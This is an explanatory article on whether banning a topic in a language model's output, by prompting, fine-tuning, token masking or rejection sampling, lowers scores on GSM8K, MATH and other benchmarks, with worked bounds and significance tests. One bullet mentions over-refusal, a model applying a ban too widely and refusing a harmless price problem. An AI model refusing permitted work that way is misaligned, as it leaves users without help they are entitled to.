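# Does making a language model avoid a topic lower its scores on mathematics and other general benchmarks?

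## How is a model made to avoid a topic, and why might its mathematics suffer?

A running-shoe shop puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that answers questions by producing text, and the owner instructs it never to discuss a rival shop we'll call Prime Sport. Customers ask the chatbot about shoes, but they also ask it to do arithmetic, such as working out the price of three pairs after a 15% discount or how many weeks a training plan takes at 20 miles a week. The owner asks whether the chatbot still does arithmetic as well as it did before the ban.

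Developers routinely tell models to avoid topics. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of an airline that tells its customer-service model "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to", probably so that customers don't take a remark about rain as a forecast of delays. *Using the system role*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends wording such as "DO NOT talk about ..." for developers who want to restrict topics. If such an instruction also makes a model worse at arithmetic, that is a collateral loss, meaning a drop in performance on tasks the instruction wasn't meant to affect.

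A constraint is any condition that the model's output must meet. The shop could choose a topic ban or a word ban. A topic ban forbids a subject, so "the big sports shop across the road" breaks it even without the rival's name. A word ban forbids particular words or characters. If the shop bans the word "prime", the chatbot can still describe the rival, but it can no longer explain what a prime number is. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* makes the same distinction. AWS's topic filter detects a theme from context, and AWS tells customers not to use it to catch a competitor's name. It sells a separate word filter for that.

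### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, as Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, write it:

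P(w1 … wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1 … wn−1)

Suppose a customer asks where to buy trail shoes, and the model has written "You can find them at" so far. For simplicity, suppose the next token can only be "Prime" (probability 0.5), "our" (0.3) or "most" (0.2). Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "Prime". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "Prime" half the time. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "Prime" from 50% to about 66%.

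Ordinary sampling often discards some tokens even without a ban. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total and drops the rest. Unlike top-p sampling, which drops only unlikely tokens, a ban may remove the most likely one.

The chatbot works out a discount by this same procedure, unless its developer has connected a calculator. Each number it writes depends on the words and numbers before it, so the written steps are part of the calculation. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model with 6 billion parameters to solve school problems. It got 20.6% right with written steps, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give just the final answer. That model is old and weak, but the result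 explains why someone might worry that a rule on wording would harm a model's mathematics.

### Where a constraint can act

The probability of each token depends on the preceding text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A developer can change the text, the weights, or how the next token is selected from those probabilities. Wang and colleagues group the methods similarly, but also include those that edit the model's internal activations while it runs.

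The easiest way to make a model avoid a topic is to put the ban in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message. The system prompt stays there for every turn of the conversation, so the shop's ban is part of the input both when a customer asks about trail shoes and when the customer asks for 15% of 240. The ban shifts the probabilities of all tokens somewhat but rules none of them out, so the probability of "Prime" may fall from 0.5 to 0.01 but not to zero.

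Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with the answers the model should give, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, used this method to confine models to a chosen task. They trained the models to give the correct answer from an existing dataset when a request was within the task, and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. This goal is stricter than a topic ban. A model confined to judging film reviews should refuse arithmetic, whereas refusing arithmetic counts as damage under a topic ban, which still allows it.

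Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Let g(answer) be the log-probability of an answer under the model in training minus its log-probability under the original model, so that g measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer. DPO then minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [g(better answer) − g(worse answer)])

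where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains on the worse one. The number β decides how soon the pressure stops. Once β times the bracket reaches about 5, the loss is close to zero and the pair has little further effect. With β = 0.5 that takes a bracket of 10; with β = 0.1, a common choice, it takes 50. A large β therefore tends to keep the model nearer to where it began.

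The research closest to the shop's case used this method. For *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. A second model wrote conversations in which a chatbot mentions the alternative it should avoid, then criticized the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to steer back to the permitted one. The training treated the rewrite as the better answer and the original reply as the worse. The dataset contained 162,000 conversations. The training aimed to make the model obey whichever ban is in the system prompt, so that a developer would not have to retrain it for each new rival. Castricato and colleagues chose β = 0.5 because they wanted the model to behave otherwise like the one they started from.

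Neither kind of fine-tuning directly protects arithmetic. Both losses cover only the answers in the training data, so if that data contains no arithmetic, the loss won't reflect a change in how the model does it.

Developers often fine-tune through a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which limits how much can change. The method freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and trains only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16, the size that Yunis and colleagues used, adjusts 131,072, or less than 1% as many. The developer can remove the adapter to restore the original model, but while it is attached, it is used in computing every answer, including answers to mathematics problems.

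Token masking, also called constrained decoding, changes the draw itself. Before each draw, a checking program tests whether the text would still be acceptable with each possible next token added. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026), the checker returns a list of zeros and ones, and the software sets the probability of each failing token to zero and samples from the rest. In the example above, masking "Prime" leaves probabilities of 0.3 for "our" and 0.2 for "most", which the software rescales to 0.6 and 0.4. Neither the model nor the prompt changes. Masking also gives a firmer guarantee than prompting or fine-tuning because it removes an option entirely, while those methods only change the option's probability, as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out.

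OpenAI offers developers something close to this in its commercial service, by letting them add a bias between −100 and 100 to the score of any token. A bias of −100 multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10^−44, which effectively bans it. Because the ban applies only to that token, OpenAI warns that the word can still appear with different capitalization or split into smaller tokens. If the banned token is only part of a word, the bias can also affect other words that contain it. The model can also express the same meaning with a different word. In OpenAI's example, when "pot" is banned from a sentence about making soup, the model may use "saucepan" instead.

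Masking needs a checker that can judge unfinished text. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) covers only constraints where a program can tell at each step whether an acceptable ending still exists, such as the grammar of a programming language. A list of forbidden words can also be checked this way, but a topic usually can't, because half a sentence seldom shows what the whole sentence is about.

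The natural way to enforce a topic ban is to let the model finish, judge the whole answer, and draw a new one if it breaks the ban. This is called rejection sampling, and it preserves the relative probabilities of the acceptable answers. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that masking in general does not. Rejection sampling takes more computing time, however. If a fraction a of answers passes, the model needs 1/a attempts on average. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a small Llama model for database test files in a strict format, 2 of 500 passed, or one usable file per 250 attempts. AWS's topic filter avoids repeated attempts by sending the customer a fixed message instead of an answer when it detects a forbidden topic.

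In its narrow sense, "constrained sampling" means changing only how a model's tokens are sampled. *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints* (2024), for instance, contrasts it with putting the constraint into a prompt. Prompting and fine-tuning can also be used to constrain the output. The shop owner cares about the model's output and its arithmetic, so he or she has reason to ask about all three methods.

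### What the benchmarks ask

Researchers check whether the constraint has made the model worse at arithmetic by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, once with the constraint and once without.

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, holds about 8,500 school word problems, of which *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) counts 1,319 in the test set. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should manage all of them. Today's leading models solve nearly all of them too. One of the examples that Cobbe and colleagues print goes like this, in slightly different words:

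> Tina brings three 12-packs of soda to a party of six people, herself included. Half of them drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each, and one drinks 5. How many sodas are left?
>
> Tina starts with 3 × 12 = 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 × 3 = 9, two drink 2 × 4 = 8, and one drinks 5. That makes 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so 36 − 22 = 14 are left.

The official answer is 11 because the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the total, so a model that reasons correctly loses the point. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so this matters little when comparing one model with and without a ban. Because only the final number is scored, a model can also earn the point with faulty steps.

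*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. One easy problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there is one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colors. The model must put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command, and a program compares it with the answer key, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from the test set.

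The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is one of the competitions that supplied problems for the MATH benchmark, which rates AIME problems 5 out of 5 for difficulty. Each AIME paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Lucky guesses are therefore rare, but one problem is worth almost 7 percentage points on a single paper, so small losses are hard to tell from chance.

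MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history as well as mathematics. Its test set has 14,079 four-option questions, so guessing yields 25%. In the original procedure, the model doesn't write a solution. The researchers compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and take the highest as the answer. Masking the word "prime" can't change a score obtained this way, because the model never gets to write the word, but a system prompt or fine-tuning can change it. Many later evaluations let the model reason in writing first, so a mask can affect those scores.

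Under these scoring rules, a model's score can also fall without its arithmetic getting worse, because a refusal counts as wrong, and so does a correct number written outside the answer box.

### How a ban could lower the scores

A ban on Prime Sport could cost the chatbot points in several ways:

- Masking can block a word that a solution needs, as a ban on "prime" does in number theory, and push the model into a wording from which it is less likely to reach the answer.
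- An instruction about a rival shop is irrelevant text in front of every sum, and language models, as Yunis and colleagues note, can often be distracted by irrelevant context.
- The model may apply the ban too widely and refuse a harmless problem about prices in two shops, a mistake known as over-refusal.
- Fine-tuning changes weights that arithmetic also uses, and Askell and Carlsmith, writing about a model's character and not its mathematics, warn that training even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects.

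## How much should an ideal topic ban cost?

Some drop in scores may be unavoidable. If the chatbot would have solved a problem using a remark about Prime Sport, the ban removes that solution, and what the chatbot writes instead may be wrong. An ideal ban would remove such solutions and change nothing else.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, define this ideal precisely. Let p(y) be the probability that the model, with no ban in place, gives the answer y to some question, and let C be the set of answers that comply with the ban. The ideal model gives y the probability

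p(y | C) = p(y) × 1[y in C] / Z

The factor 1[y in C] is one if the answer y complies with the ban and zero otherwise. Z is the total probability of the compliant answers, which is the chance that the model would have complied without the ban. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. Rejection sampling, which redraws whole answers until one complies, produces exactly this distribution. Here y means everything the ban applies to, including the working if the ban covers it.

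The ideal model keeps the original model's relative odds among compliant answers. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that is 100 times as likely to say that potato farming began in South America as in Africa. The ideal model keeps that ratio under any constraint that both sentences satisfy. They also prove that, of all models that never break the constraint, the ideal model is closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. That divergence is −log Z.

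### The 1 − Z bound

Another measure, total variation distance, translates more directly into benchmark points. It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. No event can differ in probability by more than that, so the distance also limits how much the probability of a correct answer can change.

The ideal model divides the probability of each compliant answer by Z, which is at most one, so no compliant answer becomes less likely. The banned answers lose all their probability, which totals 1 − Z. The distance between the original and ideal models is therefore 1 − Z, and an ideal ban can't change accuracy by more than that.

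The exact change is often smaller. Suppose that, on a given question, the model's compliant answers are right with probability r and its banned answers with probability s. The original accuracy is Z × r + (1 − Z) × s, and the ideal model's is r, so

change in accuracy = (1 − Z) × (r − s)

An ideal ban lowers the score only if the banned answers were right more often than the others, and raises it if they were right less often.

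Each question has its own Z, and the bound for a whole benchmark is the average of 1 − Z over its questions. Say the shop's chatbot, without the ban, answers the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, and three of its solutions touch the topic. Under rejection sampling, the software keeps the other 1,316 solutions and redraws those three. In the worst case, all three were right and all three replacements are wrong, which lowers the score by 3/1,319, or about 0.23 percentage points. One run gives only a rough estimate of Z, because a count of three is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.7%. Running the test several times would give a firmer figure.

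When a question has no compliant answer, Z is zero and the formula is undefined. The best the chatbot can do is decline, which loses at most one point on that question and stays within the bound.

A ban on gambling could lower scores much more. A solution to a problem about dice will usually mention dice, so if the ban counts dice as gambling, Z may be close to zero on every such problem. If 20 of 100 problems in a probability test involve dice, the bound allows a loss of almost 20 points.

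However, this upper limit is a poor prediction of the actual loss. Suppose the model talks about dice in 60% of its attempts at a dice problem, and gets 90% of those right. In the other 40%, it lists pairs of numbers from 1 to 6 without saying where they come from, and gets 70% right. Its accuracy is 82% without the ban and 70% with an ideal ban, so it loses 12 points, although the limit is 60. If the lists were right 90% of the time and the attempts that mention dice 70%, an ideal ban would raise accuracy from 78% to 90%.

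Much of the research on constrained generation deals with constraints that the original model rarely satisfies, so Z is tiny. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, warn that the conditional distribution can differ substantially from the original model's when Z is small. A measurement by Kim and colleagues shows how much it matters whether a constraint requires something or bans it. They required a small model, Gemma-2B, to include the word "amazing" in texts of 30 tokens, which it did unprompted in only about 0.23% of cases. Z is therefore about 0.0023, and the ideal model lies at a distance of about 0.9977 from the original. If the word were banned instead, the distance would be only about 0.0023. Banning a topic that rarely comes up in a mathematics test is like banning "amazing", so warnings based on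 strict requirements apply to it only weakly.

### Why token masking gives a different distribution

Token masking generally does not produce the ideal distribution. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that writes two letters, each equally likely to be A or B, when AA is banned.

| String | No ban | Ideal ban | Token masking |
|---|---|---|---|
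| AA | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| BA | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The mask removes nothing at the first letter, because A can still lead to AB. So the model writes A half the time, and the mask then leaves only B. This moves all the probability of AA to AB, whereas the ideal ban spreads it evenly over the three remaining strings.

The effect can be much worse when the only permitted continuation is unlikely. Melcer and colleagues point out that if the model followed A with B once in 10,000 times, masking would still produce AB half the time, whereas the ideal model would produce it about once in 10,000 times. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". An ideal model would seldom start a sentence with "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", since the natural next word is forbidden. A masked model starts the sentence as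 often as before and then has to finish it some other way.

To avoid this, the software would have to take the rest of the text into account at every step. Alpay and Senturk give the exact correction:

ideal probability of token v = p(v) × h(v) / h(now)

Here h(now) is the probability that the unconstrained model would produce a compliant text if it continued from this point, and h(v) is the same probability after it adds v. In the two-letter case h(now) is 3/4 and h(A) is 1/2, so the ideal model chooses A first with probability 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. Masking in effect replaces every h(v) above zero with one. Alpay and Senturk prove that a masked step matches the ideal exactly when h is the same for every permitted token. In an arithmetic problem about shoe prices, nearly every continuation avoids the rival shop, so h stays close to one and masking should come close to the ideal.

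Computing h exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain why this is intractable for a neural network and show how badly a mask can perform without h. They asked the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they applied a mask that permitted only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the mask then permitted only 00000. An ideal constraint would have kept the share high, because 00000 is a very unlikely complete answer to that request. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model assigns equal probability to 17 permitted strings but masking does not give each one a probability of 1/17.

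Several methods try to recover the ideal distribution with a manageable amount of computation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, draws an answer, records how much probability the mask removed, lowers its estimates of h accordingly, and draws again. With enough draws, it converges to the ideal distribution. In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025) start from a sentence the model wrote without the ban, sample compliant sentences close to it, and choose among them using weights that correct for the bias this sampling introduces.

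When a model produces a forbidden token, masking deletes only that token, ASAp goes back to the beginning, and Melcer and colleagues' algorithm, AprAD, goes back part of the way, usually to a recent point where the model had several plausible options. They compared the methods on 25 requests such as "Describe elephants" with one vowel forbidden, and four people rated the quality of the texts from 1 to 5. Unconstrained texts, all of which broke the ban, averaged 4.68, AprAD 4.52 and masking 3.56. For example, when the letter I was forbidden, the masked model wrote instructions for tying a "necktube" and gave measurements in "unches". ASAp averaged 1.72 because the researchers stopped each attempt after 2,000 model calls, by which point it had often produced no more than a few words. AprAD needed about four calls per token.

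With only 25 texts per method, the averages are rough, but the gap between masking and AprAD is large, and both methods enforced the same ban. A vowel ban is also an extreme case because almost any word can break it. If each token has just a 1% chance of breaking a ban, a 100-token text complies 37% of the time and a 1,000-token text about once in 23,000 attempts. A ban on mentioning a rival shop, by contrast, hardly ever applies when a model is solving a maths problem.

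### Can masking make a right answer less likely?

Researchers disagree about how much masking harms performance. Dang, Song and colleagues write in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that masking biases sampling and degrades performance. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions.

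Their proof takes only a few steps. Take a sequence of tokens s1, s2, ..., sT that the constraint permits. At step t, let Zt be the total probability that the model gives to all permitted next tokens. Masking divides the probability of each permitted token by Zt, so the probability of the token st rises from p(st) to p(st)/Zt. Multiplying over all the steps gives

masked probability of the sequence = original probability / (Z1 × Z2 × … × ZT)

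Each Zt is a probability, so their product is at most one and dividing by it can't lower the sequence's probability. In the two-letter example, the mask removes nothing along BA, so its probability stays at 1/4. For AB, Z1 is 1 and Z2 is 1/2, which doubles its probability to 1/2. If the sequence is the correct final answer, the model is at least as likely to give it with the mask as without, and more likely if the mask removes any token with a positive probability along the way. The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that at every step at least one permitted token has a positive probability.

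The same inequality yields a bound for masked answers as a whole, though Nguyen and colleagues do not derive it. The bound comes from applying their formula to complete outputs, including the working. No permitted output loses probability, and the banned outputs together lose 1 − Z. The total variation distance between the masked model and the original is therefore 1 − Z, the same as for the ideal ban, and accuracy can't change by more than that. In the two-letter table, both bans move exactly 1/4 of the probability and differ only in where they move it.

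The deduction, like the proof, needs a permitted token at every step, and it also needs the output to end. *Decode-Time Grammars* notes that a mask does not guarantee that the output will end, but a limit on the answer's length does, provided cut-off answers also count as outputs. A similar result holds for greedy decoding. If the model's usual solution complies with the ban, the most likely token is permitted at every step and masking changes nothing. The score can therefore change by at most the share of problems whose usual solution breaks the ban.

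This also explains how Mixtral could fall from 90% to 30% without contradicting the proof. Most of the strings in the original 90% didn't have five digits, so the constraint forbade them. Z was therefore small, and the bound allowed a large fall. If a grader had accepted only five-digit strings from the start, the unmasked model would have scored badly, and masking would have improved its score, though by less than an ideal constraint would have. The results of Park and colleagues, who compare masking with the ideal, and Nguyen and colleagues, who compare it with no constraint under the same marking scheme, are both correct.

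Two other papers measure the distortion as KL divergence and seem more pessimistic. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that each masked step adds a "projection tax" of −log Zt, so the total can grow large over a long answer. In the two-letter example, the average tax is about 0.35, compared with 0.29 for the ideal ban. But *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds from a similar derivation that the tax is small when the model already gives permitted continuations a high probability, which is usually the case when the banned topic is rare.

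Nguyen and colleagues' no-harm result holds the model's reasoning fixed and constrains only the final answer, for instance to a whole number. A topic ban also constrains the reasoning, so it may remove some of the reasoning that leads the model to the right answer. When Nguyen and colleagues extend their analysis to reasoning, accuracy drops to zero if the constraint excludes every correct combination of reasoning and answer, and is perfect if it permits only correct combinations. In practice, a constraint usually removes some correct and some incorrect combinations, and they call the effect on accuracy "indeterminate in general".

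The 1 − Z bound still limits how much accuracy can change in that third case, but it doesn't predict the direction. Correct solutions that comply with the ban can only gain probability, so accuracy can fall only if the ban removes other correct solutions. For the GSM8K example, the limit is again three problems. The bound is less useful when Z is near zero, although the loss may still be moderate. Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when Nguyen and colleagues had four small models judge film reviews without the words "Positive" and "Negative".

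### Why training can't reach the ideal

Kim and colleagues show that fine-tuning cannot, in general, make a model behave exactly like the ideal one. One reason is that standard fine-tuning, including DPO, never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero. Fine-tuning only on compliant texts is also an inefficient way to teach avoidance, because those texts never contain the forbidden word and so give no direct example of what to avoid.

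The other obstacle would remain even if a developer could set probabilities to zero. Kim and colleagues imagine a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that accepts the text only if the solution works. Checking a solution is quick. The ideal model would write only puzzles that have a solution, so you could tell whether a puzzle is solvable by checking whether the model gives it a probability above zero. If the model computed each token in a reasonable time, this would be a fast test for a class of problems that has no fast test if the standard conjecture P ≠ NP is true. In that case, no model that computes each token in a reasonable time can match the ideal for every constraint.

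This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show that a ban on a rival shop is impossible to achieve, let alone that a trained model must fall far short of the ideal. Kim and colleagues doubt that an exact solution exists even for a ban on the single word "bad", but they haven't proved it.

In their remedy, GUARD, the developer first trains a model to approximate the ideal and then applies rejection sampling to its answers. A second theorem explains how the training helps:

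KL(ideal, trained model) = KL(ideal, final output) − log(acceptance rate)

The acceptance rate is the share of the trained model's answers that pass. Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that shrinks the left side tightens the limit on both the distortion in the final output and the number of discarded answers. In the "amazing" experiment, the original model needed about 435 attempts per accepted text. After training, 41.6% of its texts passed, so it needed only about 2.4 attempts, and the output stayed close to the ideal.

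Kim and colleagues also tried prompting the model to use the word "amazing". That raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the accepted texts were further from the ideal distribution. They were less varied, and the word tended to appear near the beginning. Discarding failures guarantees compliance, but it doesn't undo other changes the prompt makes. The experiments measured closeness to the ideal distribution and included no mathematics, so they don't show how much such a change would lower benchmark scores.

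A ban on a rare topic may not need any of these methods. If the unmodified model breaks the ban in 0.23% of its answers, rejection sampling takes an average of 1.0023 attempts per answer. Kim and colleagues say that no training is necessary when the acceptance rate is high enough. However, customers have to wait until a checker has judged the complete answer.

No inequality like Nguyen and colleagues' holds for prompting or fine-tuning. Either can make a compliant, correct answer less likely, even on a problem unrelated to the forbidden topic. Suppose the shop's chatbot loses two points on GSM8K after its owner adds the ban to the system prompt, and that 1 − Z is 0.23%. If the drop isn't due to chance, at least 1.77 of those points come from using a prompt to enforce the ban, not from the ban itself. A loss below 0.23 points could come from either.

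## How small a loss can a benchmark detect?

Whether a small drop on GSM8K is due to chance depends on how many problems the test has and how steadily the model answers them. Suppose the shop's chatbot solves 1,253 of the 1,319 problems without the ban, which is 95%. On another 1,319 problems of the same kind it might have scored 94% or 96%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the problems as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate:

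standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of problems. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

| Benchmark | Problems | Score | Standard error (points) | Worth of one problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 95% | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 90% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
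| AIME, two papers | 30 | 90% | 5.5 | 3.3 |

The formula assumes that the problems are independent. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on a reading test with many questions per passage. The simple standard error is also too small if the shop owner writes ten variants of one problem and counts them as ten independent problems. Published error bars are often too narrow for other reasons too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

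If the owner treats two GSM8K scores as coming from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85 points, so a drop must exceed about 1.7 points to stand out from chance. But the chatbot answers the same problems with and without the ban, so the owner can usually detect a smaller drop by comparing the answers problem by problem.

### Comparing problem by problem

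A paired comparison looks at each problem under both conditions. Suppose the results are these:

| | Right with the ban | Wrong with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the ban | 1,223 | 30 |
| Wrong without the ban | 20 | 46 |

The ban costs a net 10 problems, or 0.76 points. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the problems whose outcome changes, here 50, help to decide whether such a difference is real. If the ban has no effect, each of them is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the question is whether 50 coin tosses would often split 30 to 20. McNemar's test uses the statistic

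(30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16. In other words, if the ban did nothing, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about 16% of the time. Researchers usually ask for less than 5%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact version that works out the coin-toss probability directly and counts only splits in the direction of a loss. For 30 or more out of 50, that probability is about 0.10.

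The paired standard error of the difference is √(50 − 10²/1,319) / 1,319, or 0.54 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.3. Because the interval includes zero, these results don't show that the ban lowers scores, but they don't rule out a one-point loss either.

If 50 GSM8K answers change between right and wrong, the exact test can detect a drop only with at least 32 losses against 18 gains, or 1.06 points. If only 10 change, it takes nine losses against one gain, or 0.61 points. The smallest drop the test can detect is five losses with no gains, because if losses and gains were equally likely, five changes would all be losses about 3% of the time. Five problems equal 0.38 points on GSM8K, 1 point on MATH-500 and almost 17 points on a 30-problem AIME set.

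In the earlier example of an ideal ban on the rival shop, the 1 − Z bound allowed a loss of at most three problems. Even if all three were lost and nothing else changed, the p-value would be 0.125. So a single run on GSM8K can't detect the unavoidable loss from banning a topic that comes up this rarely, and any loss it does detect is probably larger than the unavoidable one.

Testing a model on more questions makes it possible to detect smaller losses. Kübler and colleagues needed 20,282 questions from several benchmarks to detect a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after they reduced the precision of its working memory.

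The number of changed answers is a poor measure of harm. Kübler and colleagues tested two lower-precision versions of a smaller Llama model. One changed 8.7% of the outcomes with no loss in score, while the other changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 such comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had solved different sets of problems. Both studies concern compression, so their rates of change may not apply to topic bans, though the statistical tests do.

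### The model's own variation

Some of the 50 changes would have happened without a ban. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command and greedy decoding, and 1.3% of the outcomes changed. With different software or hardware, up to 2.8% changed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the result, which is enough to change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied. At those rates, 17 to 36 of GSM8K's problems would change even without a ban.

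Random sampling adds much more variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, sampled an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model twice at a temperature of 0.7 on 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks. The two runs had the same outcome on only 31. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for paired comparisons, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

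Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Averaging a model's scores over many answers to each problem reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang compared models on MATH-500, using about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, and found that data noise was typically less than half as large as prediction noise. Averaging can therefore make much smaller differences detectable. In a 198-question example from Miller, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

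The shop should gain even more from averaging, because a chatbot with one extra line in its prompt is far more similar to the original than two unrelated models are to each other. McNemar's test doesn't work on averaged scores, since a problem can now be 70% right. The owner can instead take the difference on each problem and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √n to get the standard error.

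Averaging over repeated runs doesn't make up for having few problems, however. Suppose a single comparison on 30 AIME problems has a prediction error of about 8 points. Averaging 64 runs per condition reduces that to 1 point, which is precise enough to tell whether the ban lowers scores on those 30 problems. Whether the result holds for competition mathematics in general also depends on how typical those problems are.

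Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers steadier, because a model behaves differently at a different temperature and its average score can shift. The owner should test at the temperature that customers will get.

### How to show that a ban does no harm

A p-value of 0.16 doesn't show that the ban has no effect on arithmetic, because almost any ban will produce a non-significant result on McNemar's test if the benchmark is small enough. On 30 AIME problems, a chatbot could fail four that it solved before the ban and solve no new ones, and the drop of 13 percentage points still wouldn't be significant.

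A non-inferiority test is the right tool. The owner first chooses a margin, the largest loss that he or she would accept, and does so before seeing any results. The ban passes if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin with 95% confidence. In the GSM8K example, the worst loss still compatible with the data is

0.76 + 1.645 × 0.54 = 1.64 points

The multiplier is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because only a loss counts against the ban. The chatbot passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1 point. Choosing the 2-point margin after seeing the 1.64-point result would be cheating.

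Singh gives a formula for the number of problems needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √f / m)²

Here f is the share of problems whose outcome changes and m is the margin, both as fractions. In Singh's collection, a typical compressed model changes 7.7% of outcomes on GSM8K, so a test would need 1,184 problems for a 2-point margin and four times as many for a 1-point margin. In the shop's case, f is 50/1,319, so the owner would need about 590 problems for a 2-point margin and 2,300 for a 1-point margin. GSM8K has enough problems for a 2-point margin in both cases, but not for a 1-point margin unless averaging reduces the noise.

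Singh presents these as sample sizes for a two-sided equivalence test, which also has to rule out a large gain, and gives the chance of passing as 80% when the true difference is zero. The chance is about 60% for that test, but 80% is correct for the one-sided test that the shop needs. If the ban lowers the score by half a point, showing that the loss is less than one point takes four times as many problems, or more than 9,000.

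The same formula gives roughly the number of problems a one-sided test needs to detect a true loss of m four times out of five. Miller does a similar calculation for a 3-point difference between two models, gets 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

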